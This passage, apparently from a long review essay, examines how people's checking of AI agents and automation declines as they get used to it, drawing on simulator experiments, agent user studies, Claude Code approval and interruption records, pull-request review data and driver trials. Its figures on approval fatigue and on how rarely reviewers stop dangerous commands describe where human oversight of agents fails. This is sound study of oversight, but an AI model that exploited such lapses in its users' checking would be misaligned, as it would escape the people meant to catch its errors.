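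A software change is the more obvious reason to test again. The committee agreed with the Pentagon's operational test office that critical systems need a new operational test before a substantive update enters service. It also noted that most AI models at the time did not learn in the field. A model can therefore stay the same for months while its users stop reading its output. Regression testing means repeating earlier tests to see whether anything has stopped working. Sparrow and colleagues think it should also address changes in missions, environments and the concept of operations, which is the official account of how people will use the system. This would cover a role shift written into the concept of operations, but not a reviewer who has started to approve requests without reading them. In that case, an accident might prompt a new test, but only after errors have got through.

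Updates at least prompt tests, but they also make role shifts harder to deal with. Speakers told the National Academies committee that a system's performance could change significantly with every update. The committee expected most later versions to need shorter tests, with the amount of testing depending on how much had changed. This makes sense for the software, but a modest change in software can lead to a large change in users' behaviour. Suppose an update halves an AI's error rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and users are so impressed that they go from catching 80 percent of its errors to catching 20 percent. The uncaught error rate doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 percent, even though a test of the software alone shows an improvement.

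Users may also trust a new version as much as the old one and skip reviews that the new one needs. If users' habits change at the same time as an update, testers will find it hard to tell which caused a change in results.

Frequent updates also make it hard to follow the advice to let users settle in before a test. If people take six months to settle into a division of work and a new version arrives every month, each version is replaced before anyone can see how people work with it once they are used to it. Testing all 60 combinations for each monthly version would take more than a million trials a year.

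### Whether this is a new problem

One objection is that AI may need only the competent use of methods engineers already have. People gain experience with every tool, so testers have always had to work with results from people who would later use the product differently. An example from the National Academies committee seems to support this objection. Through classes, simulators and flights, air crews adapt fairly quickly even to terrain-following radar, a complex system for flying close to the ground. Sparrow and colleagues note that anti-lock brakes and automatic parking generally pose no new challenges for testing. Bainbridge described the decline of monitoring in 1983, long before coding agents existed.

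Much of this is right. The mechanism is old, and the objection probably holds for AI systems with a narrow, fixed function. Sparrow and colleagues themselves think that adding a little autonomy to an existing vehicle doesn't have to raise the problems they describe.

The objection is weaker for AI agents. Anti-lock brakes do the same job after ten years as on the first day. A driver who has come to trust them cannot use them to steer, and nobody relies on her to approve each pulse of the brakes. But a programmer can move an agent from renaming files to altering a customer database without installing anything, and the case for letting it do so may depend on her catching most of its mistakes. Radar crews are a closer comparison because they have to supervise a complex system, but they receive dedicated training on it, and the testers explicitly warn them about its limits. An agent's users may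 get no such training, and the next update may change its limits.

The difference is one of degree, so testers should be able to borrow a good deal from older fields. But those fields have not necessarily solved the problem. In 2020, Porter and colleagues were still urging military testers to adopt a policy requiring any programme that needs meaningful human control to demonstrate that the way it operates provides that control.

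## Laboratory experiments on trust, checking and changing roles

The worked examples so far used invented figures for how many errors people catch. Experimenters can measure the real figures by building errors into an automated system and counting how many its users notice. Some of the clearest results on checking are more than thirty years old and come from a flight simulation that ran on an IBM personal computer.

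### Missed failures in a flight simulator

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, gave 40 people three tasks to do at once over four 30-minute sessions. Participants did tracking and fuel management by hand. An automatic routine did the third task, monitoring aircraft systems for malfunctions, and participants had to spot any it missed.

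For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either low or high. For others, the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people with the changing one. The first group included people whose routine was consistently poor, so good performance alone cannot explain why they missed more failures, and predictability seems to matter too.

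When participants had nothing else to do, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. A programmer who starts an agent and turns to other work is therefore at greater risk of missing its failures than one who watches it.

*The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993), a US Navy progress report that includes papers from the same research group, gives figures for the decline. People without pilot training detected over 75 percent of malfunctions when they monitored by hand, but only about 32 percent of the malfunctions that the automation missed. Eight experienced pilots did better, but their detection rate also fell, from about 70 percent to about 55 percent.

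People and automation together may still have done as well as people alone, or better. If a person catches 32 percent of what the automation misses, the automation needs to catch only about 63 percent of malfunctions for the pair to catch 75 percent. If it catches more than that, a complacent operator with automation will outperform a careful operator working alone. But an assurance argument would be wrong to assume that the operator catches three-quarters of the automation's misses.

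### Handing a task back to the person

*Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested a remedy in the same kind of simulation. Participants worked for three 30-minute sessions in which engine monitoring was automated. Halfway through the second session, one group took over the monitoring for ten minutes, then returned it to the automation. In another group, only people whose detection had fallen below a set standard took it over. Control groups kept the automation throughout.

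Everyone detected few failures in the first 40 minutes. After ten minutes of manual work, both groups that had taken the task back detected significantly more. Morrison's report gives early figures from 18 people without pilot training. All the groups began by detecting about 35 percent of failures. In the first ten minutes after the automation resumed, the groups that had worked by hand detected an average of 60 percent, compared with roughly 30 percent for the control group. The gap narrowed over the last half hour. The control group's low score suggests that people do not go back to careful checking on their own.

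In a follow-up experiment, participants took the task back twice, and their overall detection was significantly better afterwards than before the first return. The researchers concluded that repeated returns can sustain the benefit over long periods, though their experiment lasted only about two hours.

The two ways of deciding who should take the task back worked about equally well. An employer who cannot measure how well each reviewer detects errors, as the second method requires, could therefore have everyone do the task by hand on a fixed schedule.

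It is less clear that the remedy would work for someone supervising a coding agent. In the simulation, people working by hand looked for malfunctions, which they also had to do when backing up the automation. Writing a program by hand for an afternoon may keep a programmer's knowledge fresh, but it doesn't give her practice at finding mistakes in someone else's code.

Morrison's report also includes preliminary results on whether the person or the computer should switch the automation on and off. In some sessions, participants could automate the tracking task for two minutes at a time, which they did between 3 and 10 times in 20 minutes. In others, the computer switched the automation on and off in a pattern taken from another participant's choices. Automation slightly worsened performance in both cases, but less when the participants were in control. Performance also fell as the number of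 switches rose. The 2023 National Academies committee imagined roles that move back and forth from one situation to the next, and these results suggest that such switching can itself worsen performance.

### What more automation costs when it fails

These experiments mostly switched a whole task between the person and the machine. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Mica Endsley and David Kaber also tested intermediate levels of automation in a simulated control task. Working automation helped participants most when it carried out actions for them, but when it failed, those who had not been carrying out the actions themselves recovered less well.

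Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) pooled the results of 18 experiments in a meta-analysis, *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. They ranked systems by degree of automation, which rises when a machine takes over later stages of a task, such as deciding and acting, or does more within one stage. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people performed worse when the automation failed and were less aware of the situation. These harms were most likely when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do.

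This result matters when roles shift gradually, because a programmer who lets an agent diagnose faults and later lets it choose the repairs may see the change as one more small step. The meta-analysis suggests that this step is the one most likely to leave her unprepared for a failure. She will also see the benefit every day but the drawback only when something goes wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning have reservations about using data from experiments like these to predict performance in any reasonably complex system, because they think such systems behave in emergent and essentially unpredictable ways. They would rather build up design principles from observation. On this view, designers can use the meta-analysis to learn what to look out for, but testers cannot use it to predict how many errors a particular team will miss.

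Some older results on trust may also be less secure than their age suggests. The entry *Trust in automation. Part II. Experimental studies of trust and human intervention* in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists one attempt to repeat a 1996 experiment by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray on a simulated pasteurising plant. The data from that attempt, made in 2021, did not fit the patterns Muir and Moray had reported. One failed replication does not overturn the work on the juice plant, but it is a reason to give more weight to findings that appear in several kinds of task.

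### Beliefs that carry over between tasks

Unlike the routine in the flight simulator, which did one job, an AI assistant does many and may be good at some and poor at others. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 US adults work with a simulated assistant on three tasks: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning a day's travel and answering questions about pictures. They scripted the assistant to be right 30, 60 and 90 percent of the time, respectively.

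Each task had ten rounds, and the order of the tasks varied. In every round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated how likely the assistant was to be right next time.

Participants carried some of their confidence in the assistant from one task to the next. For each additional 10 points in their estimate of its accuracy at the end of one task, their first estimate in the next was about 3 points higher, or about 4 in a simpler statistical model. Suppose one person finishes the picture task and puts the assistant's accuracy at 90 percent, while another finishes the grammar task and puts it at 30 percent. The first person would start the travel task with an estimate about 18 points higher, though both are using the same assistant. The National Academies committee expected confidence to spread between tasks.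 In this experiment it did, but most of the difference in estimates disappeared when the task changed.

Within a task, people's estimates moved in the right direction but only about half as far as they should have under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how much new evidence should change a belief. That amount depends on how firmly someone holds the initial belief, so the researchers asked participants what they would think after one correct answer and after one wrong one. Someone who starts at 60 percent and expects to drop to 48 percent after an error should drop by 12 points when she sees one. At the average rate in the experiment, she would drop by about 6.

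Revising trust slowly keeps people from giving up on a good system after one mistake. However, if an update makes an agent worse, its users may keep handing it work for some time afterward, even when they see every error.

People's beliefs about the assistant also affected whether they let it answer. According to the statistical model, a belief 10 points higher raised the odds by about 21 percent, and self-confidence 10 points higher lowered them by about 14 percent. Both results fit the older model in which people compare their trust in a machine with their confidence in themselves.

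Participants never had to decide whether to check the assistant's work, because they saw the correct answer after every round. Biswas and colleagues defend this design by pointing out that people can often verify an AI system's output, for example by running the code it wrote. But checking takes time, and users may skip it. The experiment can therefore show how people respond to errors they see, but not how their beliefs develop once they stop checking.

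### Checking an agent's plans and actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports an experiment in which some users could check and correct an agent's work. The 248 participants gave six everyday tasks to an agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI language model. The tasks were simulated and included exchanging currency, setting an alarm and planning a trip to Japan. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. One group could not intervene, one could edit the plan, one could approve or correct each step, and one could do both.

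The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Three of the agent's six original plans were flawed. In the two groups that could not edit plans, between 79 and 97 percent of people trusted each flawed plan, depending on the task and group. For the correct plans, the range was 81 to 97 percent. People trusted correct and flawed plans almost equally, so their trust had very poor resolution, in Lee and See's terms.

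The comparison is a little unfair to the participants, because flaws in a plan did not always affect the result. The plan for paying a credit card bill was flawed, but the agent still got the right result in 78 percent of fully automatic runs. The plan for the trip to Japan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request. A participant who correctly predicted these results would have scored badly on judging the plans.

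The share of correct results is easier to interpret. The table gives it for three of the tasks, along with the average across all six.

| Task | No intervention | Edits plan | Approves steps | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Alarm | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

For the trip to Japan, approving each step helped significantly, but more than three-quarters of the people who had to approve every step still got the wrong result. They all worked at level five on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, but that did not ensure that they compared the itinerary with the request.

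In the alarm task, by contrast, the agent's plan was already correct, and people who could edit it made the results worse. The formula for the uncaught error rate assumes that a reviewer can only remove errors, but these users also added some. Involving people more in a system that works well can therefore reduce its performance.

Of the 124 participants who could correct the agent's steps, 114 did so at least once, but many did not find the errors that mattered. Taking part in both planning and execution increased participants' mental workload but did not significantly improve the average result.

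The researchers compared the four groups with each other but did not compare early tasks with later ones, so the experiment does not show whether people checked less as they went on. People with more experience of automatic assistants tended to be worse at judging whether the agent's results were correct. Habits formed elsewhere could explain this, or the more experienced people may differ from the less experienced in other ways.

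### Comfort with handing work over

In *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), ten people aged 21 to 30 used an agent to organise a seminar with four speakers and four dates, working for an hour on each of two consecutive days. Other AI models played the speakers. The agent proposed plans, drafted emails, and turned the users' corrections into written policies and templates that it used from then on.

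Participants' comfort with letting the agent plan rose from roughly 5 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale, and their comfort with letting it draft emails rose from about 5.7 to 6.8. They were much more cautious about letting it send emails without their approval, but their comfort with that also rose, from about 3 to 4.3. It did not rise for emails asking a speaker to clarify something. Participants' rating of how much they relied on the agent rose from 4.90 to 5.75.

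These figures are all ratings. Long and colleagues did not count how many of the agent's errors people caught each day. Some participants' comments suggest that they were checking less, or planned to. One said that the next day they would spend less time reading replies one by one and would look at the communication history instead. Another said they now skimmed other parts of the screen because the agent flagged problems it could not handle.

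Whether that was wise depends on how reliable the flags were. In a separate test on 100 scenarios, the best version of the flagging component was right 93 percent of the time about whether a message needed the user's attention. That figure does not separate missed problems from false alarms, and a user who reads only flagged messages especially needs to know how often problems are missed.

The agent was also adapting to its users while they got used to it. One participant edited fewer emails because the drafts had come to match their style. Editing less may have been a sensible response to better drafts, so it is unclear from the study whether users' trust was warranted or they had become complacent. In three real deployments of 4 to 12 days, the two organisers kept the right to approve every action. One still needed to go back to the simulation because real life was more complicated.

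*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) studied people at the start of this process. Twenty computer science students, none of whom had used a comparable agent, spent about 45 minutes with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. They completed five tasks and rated each on five-point scales.

The students trusted the agent least with writing and sending an email to a professor, with an average trust rating of 3.10, compared with 3.80 to 3.95 for the other tasks. This was also the task where they most wanted the agent to ask before acting, with an average rating of 4.65, compared with 2.40 to 2.85. All 20 said sending the email without asking was the riskiest part of the task, even though most thought the email was adequate or good. One student who had told the agent to send the email still thought it should have stopped for a review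 first. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without authorisation even though it did the work competently.

They also conclude that people calibrate their trust to each task. The students' trust ratings did differ between tasks, but the researchers did not compare them with the agent's measured reliability, so it is not clear that the students' trust was accurate. The students also rated the email task as less successful than the others, which may account for some of the difference.

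Pochampally and colleagues suggest that this result could be compatible with the finding that beliefs carry over from task to task, despite the apparent conflict, if people carry over their view of an agent's competence but decide separately what it may do without permission. As their confidence grew, people would then be quick to let an agent search files without approval and slower to let it send emails. Participants in *DoubleAgents* became more comfortable with automatic sending, which suggests that even the stricter limit can loosen, at least when the emails are simulated.

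Surveys give even less information about behaviour. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked 289 US adults about imagined uses of AI agents. Those who trusted the agent more wanted more automation, and many wanted to keep some oversight or the final decision. Neither their answers nor the ratings in the two agent studies show how much people review or how many errors they catch.

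### From an hour in the laboratory to months at work

The flight simulator experiments show that people can start missing failures within about 20 minutes when they have other work to do, so it is unlikely that lapses in checking always take months to develop. The experiments don't show how long this takes at work, where people have different tasks, take breaks and have to answer for the results.

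One obstacle to a better estimate is that reliable agents make few errors. If an agent errs in 1 percent of its actions and a user reviews 30 actions in an hour, she has only about a one-in-four chance of meeting at least one error in that hour. To see how she handles 20 errors, researchers would have to watch her review about 2,000 actions, which would take about 67 hours. Most experimenters cannot do this, so they use systems that fail often. The assistant in the three-task experiment was wrong in 40 percent of rounds overall, and the fully automatic agent in *Plan-Then-Execute* got 46 percent of its results wrong.

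People who see that many errors have more reason to stay alert than most users of a good agent, so laboratory experiments may understate how far checking falls. They may also overstate it, because a participant who earns a five-pence bonus for a correct result has less reason to take care than a programmer whose own product will break. Without observations from real work, it is hard to say which effect is larger.

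Some changes also take too long to appear by a second session. Over several months, practice, fading skills, colleagues' habits and updates to the agent can all affect how well a user checks its work. Some of these influences improve checking and others worsen it, so the change from the first day to the second would be a poor way to predict how well the user checks in the sixth month.

The same uncertainty applies to the remedy, ten minutes of manual work. In the simulator, its benefit had begun to fade within 40 minutes. If it fades that fast at work, a yearly refresher would do very little for checking. The participants had also used the automation for less than an hour before taking the task back. People who have used a system for a year might need much longer than ten minutes to recover the habit of checking.

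## Usage records of people working with coding agents

Companies that sell coding agents can follow the same accounts for months, which laboratory researchers can rarely do. Their logs record when a user switched on auto-approve and when she stopped the agent, but not whether she read a request before approving it, and seldom whether the action was a mistake.

### Auto-approval and interruptions in Claude Code

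*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) is the usage record that bears most directly on role shifts. In it, Anthropic, the US AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, analyzes how people supervised the agent over the preceding months. The analysis divides each session into turns. A turn starts when the agent begins working and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

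People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in roughly 20 percent of sessions. That share rose gradually to over 40 percent by 750 sessions. Interruptions also increased, from 5 percent of turns among users with about 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users.

Anthropic interprets the two trends together to mean that experienced users still supervise the agent, but at a different point in the work. New users approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

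The curves may not show how individuals change, because they compare people at different stages and few people reach the later ones. They cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of publication had averaged about five a day. These users may have been different from the start. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 of 1,000 new users always auto-approve and 800 never do. If 100 of the auto-approvers and 150 of the others reach 750 sessions, the auto-approval rate rises from 20 to 40 percent even though nobody has changed their habits. Anthropic could test for this by looking at how its heaviest users behaved in their first 50 sessions.

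At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the settings, so some of the rise in auto-approve use may come from people who wanted it all along but took a while to switch it on.

The interruption rate is also hard to interpret because turns differ in length. A later Anthropic study, described below, found that each instruction led to about 5 actions when the user seemed to be a novice at the task and about 12 when the user seemed to be an expert. If new and experienced users of Claude Code differ by the same amount, new users interrupt about 1 time per 100 actions and experienced users about 0.75 times. This is only an illustration, because expertise at a task is not the same as experience with the tool, but it shows that interruptions per turn can rise while interruptions per action fall.

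Users don't always interrupt because the agent made a mistake. Anthropic used its own model, Claude, to sort half a million interruptions by reason. In 32 percent, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17 percent, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much, and in 7 percent the user had already received enough help. Anthropic says experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. The auto-approval and interruption curves don't show that the same people do both.

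Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is consistent with people checking less because the agent has improved. However, Claude also judged which tasks had succeeded, and it could easily have counted a mistake that nobody noticed as a success. The staff's intervention rate can fall while the interruption curve rises, because the first tracks a whole company over time and the second sorts users by experience.

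All of this comes from one company's product, used mostly for programming, where people can test the result by running it. On Anthropic's public programming interface, which other companies use to build their own agents, Claude classified 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks as involving a human, but only 67 percent on complex ones. Manual checks showed that it sometimes labeled actions as involving a human when they did not, so both figures are upper limits.

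The median turn lasted around 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1 percent grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* covers Claude Code records from the customers of a software analytics vendor. In these records, people were active for at most 30 percent of the time in 83 percent of the very longest turns, compared with 9 percent of ordinary turns. Much of this difference arises because a turn is defined as ending when the user types something.

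### When the agent asks, and when users push back

A user can reasonably watch less if the agent stops to ask whenever it is unsure. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer a choice between approaches (35 percent of stops), and 11 percent of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. However, an agent can't ask about a mistake it has not detected, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude Code may not be stopping at the right moments.

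A newer, independent dataset suggests the opposite. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) contains almost 18,000 sessions from more than 700 public software projects, with data up to September 2026. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in only about 3 percent of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5 to 5.2 percent, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. The interruption rate stayed stable over the eight months of the study. This doesn't directly contradict Anthropic's curve, because *SWE-chat* tracks the rate over calendar time rather than by each user's experience. The developers had chosen to publish their sessions, so they may be unusual, and the later sessions involved newer models. Still, the disagreement is a reason not to rely on the agent's questions to replace the user's attention.

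Baumann and colleagues also counted milder objections, such as corrections and reports that something had failed. Users raised one after about 46 percent of prompts. They did so about as often when the agent wrote more than 99 percent of the code as when they wrote some or all of it themselves, so people who hand over the coding are evidently not passive. The share of sessions in which the agent writes more than 99 percent of the code rose from under 20 percent in February 2026 to over 50 percent in recent months.

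An automated security scanner found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines in code that agents wrote almost entirely, compared with 0.15 in code that people and agents wrote together and 0.12 in code that people wrote alone. Some of the difference may come from the kinds of software involved, and not every warning is a real weakness, but users had accepted all of the flagged code. Users also kept more of the agent's output in sessions where it wrote nearly everything, 65 percent of lines compared with 56 percent in shared work. Baumann and colleagues say this could mean better output or less scrutiny.

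### Which decisions people keep

Anthropic published *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) four months after its study of autonomy. The paper covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A model listed the decisions in each session. On average, users made about 70 percent of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, and about 20 percent of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and which commands to run.

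This describes how decisions are divided between user and agent in more detail than an auto-approve rate can. The typical user still makes most of the decisions about what to do but leaves the agent most of the decisions about how to do it. The agent took about 8 actions per turn when users kept control of execution, and about 16 when they left both planning and execution to it.

The study offers some support for the view that people who delegate more know what they are doing. The model rated each user's expertise at the task. Novices' sessions ended in success with firm evidence, such as passing tests, 15 percent of the time, compared with 28 to 33 percent for people at intermediate level and above, who also set off longer chains of actions. When a session ran into trouble, novices still succeeded by that standard in 4 percent of cases and experts in 15 percent.

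Part of this link may come from how expertise and success were measured. One sign of expertise was what the user asked the agent to verify, and passing tests then counted as evidence of success. Anthropic did not observe what happened to the work afterwards, so a flaw that surfaced a month later would not appear in these figures. The averages also don't show whether a given user hands over more decisions over time, which is how a role shift would appear in such data.

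### Reviewers who see the same agents again and again

Programmers usually propose a change to shared code in a *pull request*, which someone else reviews before the change is added. The reviewer can approve it, request changes or just comment. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents on GitHub, a site that hosts software projects. The reviews, 11,429 in total, date from January to July 2025.

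The researchers split each person's reviews into an early and a late half. Approvals rose from 30.1 percent of early reviews to 36.8 percent of late ones. About 52 percent of reviewers approved more often in the late half, 28 percent approved less often and 20 percent did not change. Comparing people with their own earlier behaviour avoids the problem with Anthropic's curves.

The researchers also pooled the reviews and sorted them into tenths, from each person's first reviews to their last. Approval rose 14.5 points, from 27.9 percent in the first tenth to 42.4 percent in the last. That is more than twice the shift between halves, mostly because it compares the two ends of the period. The first five tenths average 29.3 percent and the last five average 36.7 percent, a difference of 7.4 points, which is close to the paired result.

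The small remainder may reflect which people are in the data. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up on the same reviews, reports nearly identical figures for each tenth, but bases them on only the 173 people with at least 20 reviews. The 6.7-point shift is the better guide to how much reviewers changed. Even in the last tenth, fewer than half of the reviews were approvals, so "rubber-stamping" is too strong a word for the group as a whole.

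Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation: reviewers inspect less after many good experiences. Their main evidence is that comments on specific lines of code fell 22 percent, from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. Reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. The researchers argue that people who had merely come to trust the agents for good reason would approve more but inspect just as closely.

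The argument is weaker than it seems, because the number of comments depends on what a reviewer found as well as how hard she looked. Many comments ask for changes, so if the code improves, a reviewer who still reads every line will approve more of it and comment less. In the follow-up, the comments people did write stayed about as specific and as long, at roughly 17.5 words in both the first and the last tenth. This is only weak evidence against a general decline in care, because a reviewer who skips the reading leaves no comment to measure.

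The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this is also inconclusive because it includes the time the request spent in a queue.

The researchers' comparison with human code rules out the possibility that reviewers had become more lenient about everything. In the same projects, approval of people's pull requests fell from 37.8 percent in January to 29.1 percent in June, while approval of agents' pull requests rose from 30.7 percent in January to 41.7 percent in July. Improvements in the agents could also explain this pattern, and all the main agents received updates during 2025.

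The researchers found that the size of agents' pull requests hardly changed, but pull requests of the same size can be better written. They also used a statistical model to separate the effect of a reviewer's experience from that of the date, and experience seemed to matter more. However, each person's later reviews also have later dates, which makes the two effects hard to separate. When the researchers analyzed the four agents separately, only GitHub's Copilot showed a clear rise, of 9.1 points. The estimates for the other three were compatible with no change, partly because fewer people had reviewed their work.

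Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. According to the follow-up, the cleanest test would be the rate of defects found after approval. Without that data, better code could explain much or all of the rise.

### What an acceptance rate can show

Users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. The company adds that constant clicking leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97 percent.

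Most requests are for routine actions that even a perfectly careful user would approve, so the high approval rates are not necessarily alarming. The rise from 93 to 97 percent is equally ambiguous. In the following invented example, users refuse only mistaken requests.

| Situation | Mistakes per 100 requests | Refused | Let through | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 7 | 7 | 0 | 93% |
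| Better agent, same checking | 3 | 3 | 0 | 97% |
| Same agent, less checking | 7 | 3 | 4 | 97% |

The last two rows look identical in an approval log.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, so they don't click "yes" to everything. They may be able to judge a plan quickly because it concerns what they want, while a permission prompt may show a technical command in the middle of a task they are no longer following closely. This contrast fits the finding that people keep most planning decisions and give up most decisions about execution. But rejecting a plan can express a preference, and the 39 percent figure doesn't measure how many of the flawed plans users caught.

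### More efficient supervision or less scrutiny

In its February study, Anthropic presents rising auto-approval as a move to more efficient supervision, and it uses the study to argue against rules that would require people to approve every action. Yu and colleagues interpret the rising approval of agents' code as a loss of scrutiny. By August, Anthropic itself was saying that manual approval "can become habitual". Both views can be right if people supervise plans and results more skilfully while paying less attention to individual actions.

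In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. About 69 percent of those surveyed said they interrupted or redirected agents when necessary, which supports Anthropic's account. But 34 percent said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 32 percent said they paid less attention once an agent had performed reliably. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after noticing that the requests were all similar. Another said they had three hours to deliver something and didn't read any of it.

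Salerno and colleagues conclude that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a deadline rather than growing trust. A rising auto-approve rate therefore shows increased reliance. Anthropic calls the gradual rise a sign of accumulating trust, but the data alone don't establish that.

In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers about how carefully they reviewed agents' code and how often they approved agents' actions without close review (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Among the other developers, 67 percent did, and the difference was not statistically significant.

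For many actions, it is sensible to leave the check until the end. If an agent edits a file badly, the developer can see the mistake in the finished code and undo it. But if the agent deletes a database or sends a password somewhere, the code may still look perfect, so inspecting it afterwards can't replace approving such actions beforehand.

Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who gave their agents more autonomy were replacing approvals with other protections. These developers also tended to approve more without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. Only 20 percent of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did. Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy problem with agents, 70 percent often approved some actions without close review, compared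 with 43 percent of the rest.

These are self-reports from a single point in time, and people who use agents heavily may both hear about more problems and approve more actions. Still, the reports are evidence against the idea that supervision has only changed form.

How much this matters depends partly on how many actions cannot be undone, because interrupting after such an action would not help. In its February study, Anthropic estimated that 0.8 percent of the actions on its public interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A typical Claude Code session has about four turns of ten actions each. If the same share applied there, a user would encounter an irreversible action about once every three sessions.

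### The share of real errors that people catch

Measuring the share of an agent's real errors that its users catch, early on and after months of use, would best distinguish the two readings. If users auto-approve more actions but still catch the same share of errors, their supervision has become more efficient. A smaller share would mean they scrutinize the agent less, although it might have improved enough to make up for that.

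Anthropic has published one measurement that comes close to a test of this shift. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study and did not tell them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

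If these figures hold for ordinary users, someone who approves each action by hand stops only 13.6 percent of dangerous commands and lets 86.4 percent through. Switching to auto-approve would let them all through, an increase of about 16 percent. Someone who has already answered 50 prompts would have lost most of that protection before switching, so the increase would be only about 5 percent.

The real rate could well be higher. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose from a bad command. Each saw only one dangerous prompt, so the fall from 17 to 5 percent compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. The experiment also measured the decline within a single session, so it does not show what happens over six months of use. Anthropic published it to argue for replacing manual approval with an automatic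 check, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly.

Researchers could get better data by following the same users in their own work from their first weeks with an agent. They would need to find the agent's errors without relying on users to notice them, for example by tracing later defects, commissioning independent audits or planting harmless mistakes. They would have to count both the errors users stopped at a prompt and those they corrected afterwards, and report irreversible errors separately. Such studies are slow in a laboratory because errors are rare, but a company with millions of sessions would have less trouble collecting enough of them.

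New records will also start from a different baseline. The models in the February study have since been replaced, and on 14 August 2026 Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on most of its individual and team plans. In this mode, the agent no longer asks the user to approve actions. Instead, an automated check reviews each action and blocks those it classifies as risky. Before the change, a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether, and 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed them or clicked "don't ask again" for commands.

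By changing the default, the vendor shifted roles for everyone who had not chosen a setting. New users may never go through a period of approving each action, so the share of sessions on auto-approve will no longer show how their behaviour changes with experience. They may also have fewer chances to learn what the agent's mistakes look like before they have to catch one that the automated check missed.

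## Driver field trials and accident investigations

Unlike the logs of coding agents, a camera in a car can record whether the driver's hands are on the wheel and what else she is doing. Researchers have used such cameras to study how people supervise automation over several weeks of ordinary driving.

The cars in these trials had *partial automation*, which steers and controls speed on suitable roads while the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. The driver is like a programmer who has switched on auto-approve but should still stop the agent if something goes wrong.

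### A month with partial automation

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation funded by car insurers, ran the trials with the AgeLab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) covers the first, in which ten volunteers drove a Volvo S90 for a month and used its Pilot Assist system when they liked. By the end, drivers using Pilot Assist were more than 3 times as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

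These are corrected figures. After publication, IIHS found errors in the video coding, had all the video recoded and recalculated the results. It also withdrew the data from ten drivers of another car; those data had not gone through the same checks.

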